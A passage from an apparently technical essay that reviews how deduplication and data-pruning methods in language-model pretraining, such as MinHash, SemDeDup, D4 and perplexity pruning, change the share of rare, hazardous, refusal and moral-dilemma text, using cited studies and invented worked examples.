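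With near-copies, the choice of which one to keep also affects the content. Suppose a forum moderator edits the quantities out of a post about making something dangerous. A rule that keeps the newest copy will tend to keep the edited post, while a random choice between the two keeps the original half the time. But the newest copy isn't always safer. If someone reposts an old question without the reply that refused to answer it, and the two pages still match, keeping the newest copy removes the refusal.

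### What a one-copy rule does to rare content

Keeping only one copy of each text removes the difference between a text posted once and one shared by ten thousand people. That difference carries some information, because people repost things they find useful, moving or alarming, and newspapers reprint the same agency story. But much repetition has nothing to do with human interest. Lee and colleagues found that many near-duplicates in C4 were computer-generated, such as flight adverts that differ only in the cities and dates. In K2's data, clusters of a thousand or more documents were usually disclaimers or terms and conditions.

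How deduplication changes a text's share of the corpus depends on how much the whole corpus shrinks. If one of a text's C copies is kept, and the corpus keeps a fraction K of its tokens, the text's share is multiplied by 1/(C × K). Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied document-level MinHash to a version of FineWeb-Edu and kept 1.01 trillion of 6.28 trillion tokens, or 16%. At that rate, a text's share is multiplied by about 6.2/C, so texts with up to six copies gain share and texts with seven or more lose it.

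The following three cases apply this arithmetic to invented examples. They are reasoning, not measurements.

If instructions for something dangerous circulate in a hundred near-identical copies and deduplication keeps one, their share of the corpus falls to about 6% of what it was. But a technical page that goes from two copies to one triples its share, because the corpus as a whole shrinks by more than half. This more obscure page may be the worse of the two for safety because it is harder to find by other means. Removing exact and near-identical copies also misses instructions that someone has rewritten in different words, which only methods based on meaning can catch.

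Suppose the stock refusal "We are unable to give legal advice about individual cases" appears on 5,000 otherwise different pages. Exact hashing and MinHash compare whole documents, so they keep all 5,000 copies, and the sentence makes up a larger share of the data once other duplicates are removed. Substring removal also misses it because it is shorter than 50 tokens. Only a method that compares single lines or sentences would cut it to one copy. Substring removal does catch a disclaimer that runs to a long paragraph, and MinHash removes duplicate pages that contain nothing else. Deduplication therefore cuts stock refusals heavily only when they are long, when they fill the page, or when developers deduplicate by line or sentence.

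There is some evidence that a lot of short repeated text survives document-level deduplication. After deduplicating their corpus this way, Wang and colleagues split it into sentences and found that 16.7% of the text was in sentences that occurred more than twenty times.

A moral essay that appears only once in the data loses nothing to deduplication, so its share rises about sixfold. The share of every other unique page rises by the same factor, including garbled pages and lists of keywords. How much the essay's larger share matters depends on what else was unique.

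### What happens to memorized text

Early research on deduplication was mostly about memorization, because a model that recites its training data can expose private information. Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one on the original C4, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents and one on C4 without repeated substrings. They generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt and measured the share of tokens that belonged to 50-token passages copied from the training data. After one pass through the data, the share was 1.9% for the model trained on the original C4, 0.19% for the one trained without near-duplicates and 0.14% for the one trained without repeated substrings.

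The models trained on deduplicated data were also worse at predicting held-out text that had near-copies in the original training set. In a smaller version of the experiment, all the models did about equally well on unique text. These results are consistent with the amount of text removed. Deduplication removed most copies of heavily repeated text but only a few percent of C4 overall, so the share of unique text barely rose. Lee and colleagues did not study what kinds of text they had removed or whether removing it did harm.

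In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested the same three models on passages grouped by how often they occurred in the original C4. They gave each model the start of a passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Among passages repeated fewer than 35 times, the model trained without repeated substrings completed 1.2%, compared with 3.6% for the model trained on the original C4. Deduplication did not help for passages repeated more than about 100 times.

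Carlini and colleagues suspect that deduplication at this scale inevitably misses some copies. If it misses one copy in a hundred, a text with 5,000 copies still appears fifty times. The estimate for the hazardous text is therefore probably too optimistic for the most notorious material, which has the most copies.

#### The Pythia models

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) provides the most useful set of models for comparing training with and without deduplication. At each of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, it includes separate models trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and on a copy from which MinHash had removed near-duplicates. The original has 334 billion tokens and the deduplicated copy 207 billion, but every model trained on about 300 billion. A unique document therefore appeared in training about 0.9 times on average with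 the original data and 1.45 times with the deduplicated data, so its share of the training tokens rose by about 60%.

Biderman and colleagues found that deduplicating the Pile had no clear benefit for language modeling. One explanation they offer is that its makers had repeated certain sources on purpose, so some of the duplicates were good text. Another is that deduplication helps mainly when the duplicates are poor text, as they may have been in other studies.

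Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) report in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* that memorization also fell, but only slightly. They suggest that the extra half pass through the deduplicated data may have cancelled some of the benefit. Developers who deduplicate and then repeat the smaller corpus, as Reflection did for Beam, are likely to see a similar effect.

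### Why removing more copies made the data worse

*The FineWeb Datasets* gives the clearest evidence that unique text is not necessarily good text. The FineWeb team began with 96 snapshots of the web, taken over about ten years, which contained 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering. Many pages appear in several snapshots because the crawler visited them repeatedly.

The team first deduplicated across all snapshots, working from the newest to the oldest. This removed up to 90% of the data in the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens overall. Models trained on the result were hardly better than models trained on the data before deduplication.

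To find out why, the team looked at one snapshot from 2013. Deduplication had kept 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. The team removed duplicates within the discarded text, which left 171 billion tokens. They then trained one model on the kept text and a second on those 171 billion tokens. The second model did better. The kept text contained more adverts, incoherent keyword lists and badly formatted pages.

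This probably happened because good pages tend to stay online. A good page from 2013 also appeared in later snapshots, so the procedure kept a later copy and deleted the 2013 one. Only pages that never appeared again were left in the 2013 snapshot. The full corpus still contained the good text, but deduplication had removed its extra copies without removing any of the short-lived junk.

Deduplicating each snapshot separately worked better, leaving 20 trillion tokens and matching the benchmark scores of RefinedWeb, a strong earlier corpus. The team suspects that most of the benefit comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents, and that removing clusters smaller than about a hundred can do harm. It also tried lighter ways to deduplicate across snapshots, such as keeping one copy of each web address or line, but all of them lowered the scores. FineWeb therefore still contains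 short stock refusals that line-level deduplication would have removed.

Deduplicating each snapshot separately also gives more weight to pages that stay online. A forum thread that stays up for years can keep dozens of copies, while a page soon taken down keeps one or two. Hosts often take pages down because they are harmful or illegal, so this may unintentionally reduce the share of some dangerous content. Deduplicating across snapshots would remove that effect. The FineWeb team measured only benchmark scores, so the effect on dangerous content is an inference.

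Small experiments can miss these effects. The FineWeb team considered a corpus of 20 trillion tokens in which every document has a hundred copies. In a random sample of a billion tokens, almost every document would appear only once, so researchers would learn almost nothing about duplicates from a model trained on the sample. A small test of how deduplication affects refusals would have the same problem unless its sample kept each document's copies together.

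### What leftover copies cost

Developers have good reason to remove copies even if they aren't worried about memorization. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on deduplicated FineWeb-Edu. In each run with repetition, 90% of the tokens came from documents that appeared once and 10% came from a smaller pool of repeated documents. They varied the pool's size across runs, from a large pool repeated a few times to a tiny one repeated thousands of times.

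The damage was greatest when a medium-sized pool of text was repeated a moderate number of times. The 344-million-parameter model did worst with about 155 repeats of a pool of 4.5 million tokens. Its error on held-out text matched that of a model trained without repetition on 67% as much compute, so the repeated tenth of the data had wasted about a third of the compute. Text repeated only a few times is almost as useful as new text, and a tiny pool is probably easy to memorize. A medium-sized pool repeats often enough for the model to memorize it, and is large enough that doing so takes up much of the model's capacity.

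Larger models reached their worst point at fewer repeats. The 34-million-parameter model reached it at about 1,400 repeats, and on the best-fitting curve this number falls almost in inverse proportion to model size. Extending the curve to 7 billion parameters would put the worst point at about eight repeats, but Chudnovsky and colleagues caution against using it to make exact predictions for very large models. They also cite earlier work in which repeating a whole corpus up to about four times did almost no harm, so the harm comes from repeating a small part of the data much more than the rest.

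A hazardous text with about a hundred copies could fall in this range, where repetition worsens the model's predictions, so even developers who care only about efficiency would want to remove most of the copies. Chudnovsky and colleagues measured only prediction error on held-out text, not what the models learned from the repeated documents.

### Keeping several copies on purpose

If one copy is too few and all of them are too many, developers can choose a number in between. Wang and colleagues, at the Chinese company Tencent, do this for passages within documents. They split documents at line and sentence boundaries, replace numbers in ordinary text with placeholders so that templates match, and count how often each passage occurs in the whole corpus. They then set the number of copies to keep from the passage's frequency C and its length L in characters:

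- g = C × (1 − 1/N)^(C−1)
- a = 1 − L/512, or 0 if the passage is longer than 512 characters
- copies kept = 1 + (g − 1) × a, rounded up

The first line comes from an accident of older pipelines. A suffix array for a whole corpus is too large to build, so developers split the corpus into N parts and search each one separately. In the simplified version that Wang and colleagues analyze, a copy survives only if it is alone in its part. Rare repeats mostly survive because their copies land in different parts, while very common ones disappear altogether. Wang and colleagues kept the shape of this curve, added a minimum of one copy and treated N as a setting, which they fixed at 33.3. The formula then gives:

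| Occurrences in the corpus | Copies kept, 100 characters | Copies kept, 400 characters | Copies kept, 512 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 33 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| 100 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The reasoning is that a short passage with a few copies is often a quotation or a common phrase, while a long or very frequent one is usually a template. Wang and colleagues inspected samples and found that the frequent passages were mostly menus, licenses, adverts and copyright notices.

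Another rule limits deletion to runs of surplus passages that are at least 100 characters long. The sentence about legal advice has 58 characters, so the method keeps it in a forum reply where the surrounding text is original. The method would usually delete it from a page footer, along with the other boilerplate there. This is a sensible way to treat refusals because it keeps the ones that someone wrote in answer to a question, although Wang and colleagues designed the rule only to avoid chopping documents into fragments.

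They tested the method by training models with 30 billion parameters on 295 billion tokens each. The average score over eight benchmarks was 51.5 with document-level MinHash alone, 52.1 when they also cut every repeated passage to one copy, and 52.9 when they instead kept a variable number of copies. Sharded substring removal, an older method, scored 52.8, so the new method's 0.1-point advantage over it may be noise.

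The result on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, is more relevant to rare knowledge. Keeping only one copy of every passage lowered the score from 27.7 to 24.3, while the variable rule raised it to 28.1. Models seem to need some repetition to learn facts, as the experiments with invented biographies also suggest. If that holds for dangerous facts, a strict one-copy rule would weaken recall of both dangerous and harmless facts, but none of the benchmarks test this.

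#### Deduplicating first and repeating later

The K2 team removed duplicates across the entire corpus, recorded how many copies each document had, and then repeated documents according to that number. Web crawl documents with 2 to 5 copies appear three times in the mixture, those with 6 to 100 copies five times, those with 101 to 1,000 eight times, and those with more than 1,000 ten times. In other sources, any document with more than one copy appears twice. The team chose these numbers by judgment and small experiments, reasoning that a document that stays on the web for years is probably good.

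The table applies the web weights to whole documents like those in the three cases.

| Document | Copies collected | After a one-copy rule | With K2's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique moral essay | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Technical page with one mirror | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Widely copied hazardous text | 100 | 1 | 5 |
| Page of terms that includes a refusal | 5,000 | 1 | 10 |

K2's weights restore only part of the popularity signal. The hazardous text appears five times as often as the essay, compared with a hundred times as often in the raw data and equally often after deduplication without weights. The technical page counts for more than it did in the raw data, because having a single mirror triples its weight. The weights also favor boilerplate, since the largest clusters are mostly disclaimers, but documents with more than 1,000 copies make up less than 0.01% of the final mixture.

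*FineWeb2* applies the same idea to other languages and also bases how often a text is repeated partly on its quality. Models trained on the rebalanced data improved even in languages where deduplication alone had done little. In both projects, how often a text appears is an explicit choice, so developers could weight hazardous text or moral argument differently if they could identify it.

It is still unknown whether such a weight would change a model's behavior. The comparisons by Lee, Carlini, Biderman, Chudnovsky, Wang and the FineWeb team measured memorization, prediction error or general benchmarks, and none compared refusals, toxicity or hazardous knowledge with and without deduplication. The Pythia models could be used for a first test without new training, because each size was trained both with and without deduplication. However, they are small and old, and the deduplicated versions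 were trained for one and a half passes over their data, so a difference between the versions would be weak evidence at most.

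## Removing texts with the same meaning

Hashing and MinHash compare words, so two pages that make the same point in different words both stay in the dataset. To delete one of them, developers use embeddings to compare the pages' meanings.

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a language model produces for a text. The list acts as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as there are numbers, and texts with similar content tend to get arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows u and v line up:

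cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (length of u × length of v)

The result is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

### SemDeDup

Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, turned this measure into a deletion procedure, which NVIDIA now offers in its data curation software. For text, it has four steps:

1. Run each document through a small language model (125 million parameters) and save the embedding at the last token.
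2. Sort the embeddings into 11,000 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places 11,000 centers and assigns each document to the nearest.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of documents within each cluster.
4. Where a pair exceeds a chosen threshold, delete the document closer to the cluster's center.

Comparing documents only within clusters makes the computation practical, but it misses duplicates that fall in different clusters. The published pseudocode also allows chains of matches, as FineWeb's clustering does, because it deletes a document that resembles any document farther from the cluster's center, even one that is itself deleted.

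Abbas and colleagues tested the method on C4 with thresholds of roughly 0.75 to 0.90. Models trained for several passes over the reduced corpus matched a model trained for one pass over the full corpus, with 10–15% less compute. At strict thresholds, the method deleted pages built from a template in which only a name or place changed. At looser thresholds, it also deleted adverts for Nike shoes that did not always share a template.

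### D4

*D4* (Tirumala, Simig and colleagues, 2023) added a second deletion step. It first ran SemDeDup and kept 75% of the documents, then clustered those again and deleted the ones nearest each center, on the theory that the most typical examples teach a model the least. The second clustering matters because large groups of templated pages get their own cluster centers. These groups included company registration records, hotel deals and population figures for Indian villages.

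In the main test, D4 kept 25% of the documents overall, so the second step deleted two-thirds of what SemDeDup had left. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on the documents D4 kept needed 20% fewer training steps to reach the same prediction error as one trained on random documents, and its average accuracy on 16 tasks was about 2% higher. In a smaller test, two passes over 20 billion tokens chosen by D4 also worked better than one pass over 40 billion randomly chosen tokens.

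Despite its gains, D4 made models worse at predicting ordinary web pages. On one web corpus the team examined closely, predictions worsened most on pages that closely resembled the training data, which the model had predicted well before the deletion. Tirumala and colleagues argue that error on such pages is a poor guide to a model's ability, since it was slightly lower in models that did worse on the tasks. But the result also shows that thinning out one kind of text makes a model worse at predicting that kind of text, which matters if the text is about right and wrong.

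### Two posts about a dog

Consider an invented forum post:

> The woman next door gave me her spare key when she went into hospital. On Sunday I let myself in, packed up her dog's bed and bowls, and took him home. She had asked me to. Was I wrong?

A second post is identical except that the woman "had asked me not to". The first writer did a favor, and the second took someone's dog against her wishes. MinHash would usually match these two posts as well. But suppose the second writer uses different words:

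> I had a key to my friend's place while she was having her operation, and I ended up bringing her dog back to mine with all his things. She'd told me to leave him where he was. Should I apologize?

MinHash would keep both posts because they have no five-word sequence in common. A method based on meaning might delete one, because the key, the hospital, the dog and the question are the same in both. The choice would depend on which post is closer to the cluster's center, and that is unrelated to the verdict.

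A simplified calculation shows how little the deciding fact may count. Suppose each embedding has two parts at right angles, one for everything the posts share and one for whether the owner agreed. The posts have the same first part and exactly opposite second parts. If the second part makes up a fraction *q* of the squared length, then

cosine similarity = (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

The similarity falls below a threshold of 0.95 only if the owner's wishes account for more than 2.5% of the squared length. They must account for more than 5% at a threshold of 0.90 and more than 12.5% at 0.75. In the version of the first post with "not" added, "not" is one of forty words, or 2.5% of the text.

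### How well embeddings register a reversal

Tests of negation suggest that similarity scores can miss a reversal of meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) uses a long sentence about research grants, which includes the statement that funding "may be available". Adding "very well" to that statement gave a sentence with a similarity of 0.96 to the original. Negating one of the two sentences raised the similarity to 0.98, even though it reversed the meaning.

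*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compared a headline about polar bears and obesity with a paraphrase and with its own negation. Most of the general-purpose embedding models it tested did not place the paraphrase much closer to the headline than the negation. This comparison used only one headline, but *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) cites earlier studies that found the same problem in short pairs such as "I go to school" and "I do not go to school".

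The embeddings do contain some information about the negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined the text half of a model that matches pictures with captions. Adding "not" to the name of a thing moved its embedding by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction across different things. If the embeddings with and without "not" have the same length, their cosine similarity is still about 0.95. The shift is probably smaller in a forum post, where "not" makes up much less of the text than in a two-word phrase. A deduplication tool could look for this shift directly, or use an embedding model trained further on negated sentences, which *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* proposes.

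Some embeddings also miss the deciding passage because of where it appears. Tirumala and colleagues noticed that embeddings taken at the last token grouped documents by their endings. They warn that adding the same email to the end of thousands of unrelated Wikipedia articles might put them all in one cluster. Articles about suicide or domestic abuse often end with the same helpline notice, so they could be clustered together for the same reason. Two other embedding models they tried process only the first few hundred tokens. Such models would produce similar embeddings for two long threads that open with the same dangerous request, even if a later reply answered it in one thread and refused it in the other.

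These studies found that embeddings can barely separate some sentences from their opposites. The claim that semantic deduplication deletes moral edge cases or refusals is an inference from this finding and from how the algorithm works. The evaluations of SemDeDup and D4 cover prediction error and general benchmarks, not moral dilemmas or refusals.

### Isolated documents gain share

SemDeDup keeps a document that has no close neighbor, whatever the threshold, and the document's share of the corpus rises as others are removed. When SemDeDup keeps 75% of the corpus, its share rises by a third. If the document is also far enough from its cluster's center for D4's second step to keep it, its share quadruples.

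The amount of a rare kind of text partly determines whether it benefits from D4. Tirumala and colleagues divided about 600 million documents into 11,000 clusters, an average of about 55,000 documents each. A few hundred threads about lying to relatives with dementia are probably too few to form their own cluster. They would probably fall into a larger one about caring for the elderly, and D4 would keep the most unusual of them. Advice columns as a whole might be common enough to form several clusters. D4 would then delete the most typical columns first and keep the strange dilemmas, although a model may need the ordinary ones to learn what the strange ones are exceptions to.

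The effect on dangerous knowledge again depends on its popularity. Suppose a corpus contains forty differently worded versions of the same hazardous instructions, and SemDeDup keeps one of them and 75% of the corpus overall. The instructions' share of the corpus falls to about 3% of what it was, while the share of an obscure protocol that nobody has rewritten rises by a third. These figures are calculated from a hypothetical case and have not been measured.

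### The case against one hard threshold

Li and colleagues, who built the CuraWeb corpus, found that much repetition survives MinHash. After that step, they clustered the remaining documents by meaning. Some clusters held hundreds of thousands of pages, and in the worst case 99.96% of a cluster was redundant. Typical examples were salary calculators for each US state and reference pages for color codes. They also found pages that the crawler had saved several times, with changes just large enough to escape MinHash.

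Li and colleagues nevertheless argue against deleting every document that passes a fixed similarity score, such as 0.95. The same score can reflect different degrees of similarity in different embedding models. Specialist documents also share so much vocabulary that they score as similar even when their contents differ, so a fixed cutoff deletes rare technical material.

To test this, they had GPT-4o judge whether pairs of documents with similarities from 0.90 to 1.00 were duplicates. Even with the best of four embedding models, more than a third of the pairs above 0.99 were not duplicates. They therefore replaced the single cutoff with a vote. Each match adds points to a document's score, closer matches add more, and the method deletes the document only if its score exceeds 10.

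| Cosine similarity | Points per match | False positives, single match | False positives, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99–1.00 | 8 | 37.5% | 28.0% |
| 0.98–0.99 | 7 | 34.8% | 21.9% |
| 0.96–0.98 | 6 | 42.2% | 23.1% |
| 0.95–0.96 | 5 | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| 0.94–0.95 | 4 | 65.8% | 35.5% |
| 0.92–0.94 | 3 | 71.6% | 34.5% |
| 0.90–0.92 | 2 | 85.0% | 44.4% |

If mistakes on moral dilemmas are anywhere near as common, a hard threshold would delete many dilemmas that differ in substance. Voting should keep both posts about the dog if neither has other close matches, because one match adds at most 8 points. It would not protect a dilemma that hundreds of people have retold with small changes, such as the trolley problem, and one altered detail matters most in variants like these. This too is inference, because the team did not single out moral texts among the pairs it judged.

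Li and colleagues measured how their semantic step affected broad subjects. It reduced the corpus from 7.97 billion to 6.42 billion documents, a cut of 19.4%. The share of STEM documents fell from 25.1% to 19.5%, which implies that the step kept about 63% of STEM documents and 87% of the rest. This difference is large for a method designed to spare technical material. Some of the deleted pages may have been calculators and conversion tables, and the number that were distinct cannot be determined from these figures.

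The change barely affected a standard measure of diversity, the entropy of the corpus across 26 subjects. Entropy is higher when documents are spread more evenly, and it fell only from 4.427 to 4.417 bits. Li and colleagues' later steps, which favored valuable content, raised the STEM share to 33.6%. They could correct the loss because they were tracking STEM, but their 26 subjects would not have revealed a similar loss of moral edge cases.

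### What counts as a duplicate depends on the model

Another problem with a fixed threshold is that two texts may be redundant for one model but not for another. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) measured this with gradients in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*. A document's gradient is the direction in which training on that document pushes the model's parameters. If two documents' gradients point the same way, the model learns much the same thing from both.

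The team altered 1,000 educational web texts in ways that kept their meaning. They translated each text into Chinese, French and German, and made versions with random characters replaced, words dropped or every other letter capitalized. They then computed the cosine similarity between the gradients of each text and its altered versions, and compared it with the similarity for pairs of unrelated English texts.

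In small models, several kinds of altered text were no closer to the original than an unrelated English text was. The gradients mostly reflected surface features such as language and capitalization. In more capable models, the altered versions were consistently closer than the unrelated text. The same change occurred during training, and larger models reached a given level of sensitivity to meaning in fewer steps.

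Kazdan and colleagues conclude that texts with the same meaning act increasingly like exact copies as models improve. The measurements show a trend in that direction, but a text can act more like a copy than an unrelated text does and still be far from equivalent to one. Even the 7-billion-parameter model that Gaber and colleagues tested learned little about a fact from seeing it in another language.

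#### The cost of repeated meanings

To estimate what this repetition costs, Kazdan and colleagues treat a corpus as *n* documents that express *K* equally common meanings. They write ρ for the extent to which two wordings of one meaning push the model in the same direction, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (exactly). The corpus is then worth about

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

independent documents. Ten million documents that express a million meanings are worth about 5 million to a model with ρ = 0.1, but only about 1 million to a model with ρ = 0.9. The corpus has not changed, but the more capable model gets less out of it.

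Kazdan and colleagues then trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on pools of 100,000 to 100 million unique documents, drawing at random so that documents repeated. Small models performed about as expected even with small pools, while larger models fell further and further behind models trained on almost unlimited unique text. The experiment used exact repeats instead of paraphrases because these models were too small to recognize repeated meanings. The team calls this a worst case and says that large models trained on real paraphrases may behave differently.

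#### Larger corpora are more crowded

Close neighbors also become more common as a corpus grows. Kazdan and colleagues embedded about 190 million documents from an already deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu and measured how similar each document was to its nearest neighbor in samples of 10,000 to 100 million. The gap between neighbors shrank at a predictable rate up to about a million documents, and much faster beyond 10 million. In a corpus of machine-written text, the faster shrinking began at about a tenth of that size.

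The study's results suggest two problems with a fixed deduplication threshold, although it did not test any. A threshold that deletes few documents in a small trial will delete a larger fraction of the full corpus, because more documents will have a neighbor whose similarity exceeds the threshold. A moral dilemma with no close match among a million documents may have several among a billion. A threshold that removes enough repetition for a small model may also leave too much for a large one, which gives developers a reason to lower it as their models grow.

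Lowering the threshold would make the two posts about the dog more likely to be treated as duplicates, because the embedding model that compares them stays the same. Yet a larger language model may be better at learning from the difference between them. Kazdan and colleagues tested only changes that preserve meaning, so it is unknown whether the gradients of texts with opposite verdicts move apart as models improve. If they do, a fixed threshold would delete more of these pairs just as they became more useful. Comparing gradients from a capable model would avoid this problem, but it would take far more compute than running a small embedding model over the corpus.

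## Keeping the examples a model finds hard

Several other pruning methods share D4's premise that typical examples teach a model the least. They estimate how hard each example is for a model and delete the easy ones. If rare text is hard to predict, these methods should favor the long tail, the many kinds of content that each appear rarely but together make up much of a corpus. In language models, the results have often been the opposite.

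### Three measures of difficulty

EL2N, short for "error L2-norm", is the size of a model's prediction error early in training. Paul and colleagues introduced it for images in 2021. If pᵢ is the probability the model gives to label i, and yᵢ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, then

EL2N = √((p₁ − y₁)² + (p₂ − y₂)² + …)

Suppose a model gives three labels probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1:

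- If the first label is correct, EL2N = √(0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.37.
- If the third is correct, EL2N = √(0.7² + 0.2² + 0.9²) = 1.16.

The maximum score is about 1.41, which occurs when a model is certain of a wrong answer. For text, the labels are all the tokens that could come next, and a passage's score is the average over its tokens.

Distance from a cluster center needs no labels. It compares an example's embedding u with the nearest center c:

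distance = 1 − cos(u, c)

With a center at (1, 0):

- An example at (0.8, 0.6) has a distance of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.
- An example at (0.6, 0.8) has a distance of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and counts as harder.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a passage. Developers usually compute it with a reference model, which they use only for scoring. For a passage of n tokens with predicted probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

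perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

- Four tokens with a probability of 1/2 each give a perplexity of 2.
- If one of the four has a probability of 1/1000 instead, the perplexity is 9.5.

In a passage this short, one surprising word dominates the score. In a long document it hardly registers.

### Why the best choice depends on the amount of data

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, worked out when keeping hard examples should help. They analyzed the perceptron, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and answers yes or no based on the sum's sign. A "teacher" perceptron labels random examples, and a "student" perceptron tries to recover the teacher's weights from them.

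The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a probe student briefly on all the examples.
2. Measure each example's margin, which is how far it lies on the correct side of the probe's boundary between yes and no.
3. Keep a fraction f of the examples, those with the smallest margins. These are the hard ones.
4. Train a new student on what is left.

Which examples to keep depends on α, the ratio of examples to weights. When α is large, keeping the hardest examples works much better than keeping a random selection. When α is small, keeping the hardest examples works worse than a random selection, and it is better to train the student on the easiest ones.

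Locating a border by asking people which country they live in is a similar problem. At first, answers from deep inside each country show roughly where the border runs, while a few answers from people right beside it could leave its overall direction unclear. Once its rough course is known, only answers from people near it add information. Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch when they used EL2N to prune CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and trained a neural network on the remaining images.

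#### Beating the power law

A model's error usually falls as a power of the amount of training data. For one large language model that Sorscher and colleagues cite, the exponent is 0.095, so ten times as much data lowers the error by only about 20%. For a perceptron trained on random examples, error is inversely proportional to the number of examples. Progress slows because a growing share of new examples lie far from the decision boundary, where the perceptron already classifies them correctly.

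Pruning can remove those uninformative examples, but if developers keep a fixed fraction of the data, error falls exponentially only at first and then returns to the 1/α law. To continue the exponential fall, they have to keep a smaller fraction as the original collection grows, so that each example they keep still provides a useful amount of information. This reduces the number of examples needed for training, but developers have to collect many more examples than they train on.

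It also requires an accurate score. If the probe's boundary is tilted 10 degrees from the teacher's, keeping less than 24% of the examples has no benefit when data is plentiful. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. In practice, the best scores that Sorscher and colleagues tested let them discard about 20% of ImageNet without losing accuracy. Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, argue that score-based methods are generally unsuited to keeping 30% or less of the examples, and so can't beat the power law in that range.

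Another problem with applying the theory to the web is that it assumes a teacher that never makes a mistake, so every hard example has a correct label and lies close to the boundary. Web text can also be hard to predict because it is garbled.

### What happened in language models

In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared several scores on 7.6 billion tokens of web text. For each score, they kept between 10% and 70% of the data, taken from the bottom, middle or top of the score's range, and trained a new 124-million-parameter model on each selection.

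Keeping text from the middle of the perplexity range worked best, and keeping the easiest text worked worst. With a 52-billion-parameter reference model scoring the text, training on the middle half of the data improved test perplexity by 0.97% over training on all of it, and training on the middle 30% improved it by 0.80%. Pruning by EL2N, which had worked well for images, did about as well as deleting text at random.

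Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, showed that a much smaller reference model is enough. They used one with 125 million parameters to prune data for models with 1 and 3 billion. Keeping the middle half of the data by perplexity worked best for Dolma, which is mostly web pages, while keeping the half with the highest perplexity worked best for the Pile, which draws mostly on curated sources.

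The table shows benchmark scores before and after pruning, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. The average covers five categories, including symbolic problem solving.

| Corpus and model size | Average, unpruned | Average, pruned | Symbolic problems, unpruned | Symbolic problems, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile, 1 billion | 13.7 | 15.6 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Pile, 3 billion | 18.6 | 20.7 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
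| Dolma, 1 billion | 13.8 | 15.4 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Dolma, 3 billion | 19.2 | 19.8 | 4.4 | 3.3 |

In every case, the average score rose but the score on symbolic problems fell. Some of these drops are small enough to be noise, but the two larger models lost 25% and 40% of their symbolic score. The pruned models were also worse at predicting held-out text from the original corpora. On the Pile, the smaller model's test perplexity rose from 7.83 to 8.51. Ankner and colleagues' best rules would therefore have looked like failures by test perplexity, the main measure Marion and colleagues had used to judge their methods.

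#### A cheaper substitute for perplexity

*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) replaces the reference model with token counts. The method computes how common each token is in the corpus, then the average and spread of these values in each passage. Ordinary prose mixes common words like "the" with rarer ones in fairly stable proportions, so the filter deletes passages whose average or spread is far from the corpus median.

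Word-count filtering took 15 minutes for a corpus of 6 billion tokens, compared with 216 GPU hours for perplexity pruning. With half the data kept, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 9.2 on 20 benchmarks after word-count filtering, compared with 8.2 after perplexity pruning and 5.8 with no filter. On symbolic problems, however, the model trained on unfiltered data did best, scoring 13.2, compared with 11.1 after word-count filtering and 7.9 after perplexity pruning. Seo and colleagues suggest that filters remove small but useful amounts of mathematics and code.

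Perplexity pruning never became the standard final step. Pipelines such as Beam's now rank pages with classifiers trained to recognize good writing.

### Rare text and noise get the same scores

The argument for keeping hard examples to preserve rare text depends on rare text having high perplexity. Ankner and colleagues' results for the Pile contradict this for technical writing. When they kept the half of the corpus that was hardest to predict, the shares of PubMed Central (biomedical papers), ArXiv (scientific preprints) and GitHub (code) all fell to a third or less of their original size, while the shares of two web collections nearly doubled.

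The formula s′ = s × k/K, with K at one half, implies that at most a sixth of the text from those technical sources survived, while nearly all of the text from the two web collections did. Ankner and colleagues don't explain the gap. One likely reason is that papers and code are full of fixed formats and repeated terms, which make them easy for a model to predict even when people find them hard to read.

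When rare text does score as hard, it is mixed with noise that also scores as hard. A page can have high perplexity because its subject is unusual, its meaning is ambiguous or a program scrambled it. As with Feldman's singletons, the score alone can't separate useful examples from useless ones. Keeping the hardest text therefore keeps noise too, while cutting it loses rare text. Noise can also score as easy, because models can often predict meaningless repetition easily.

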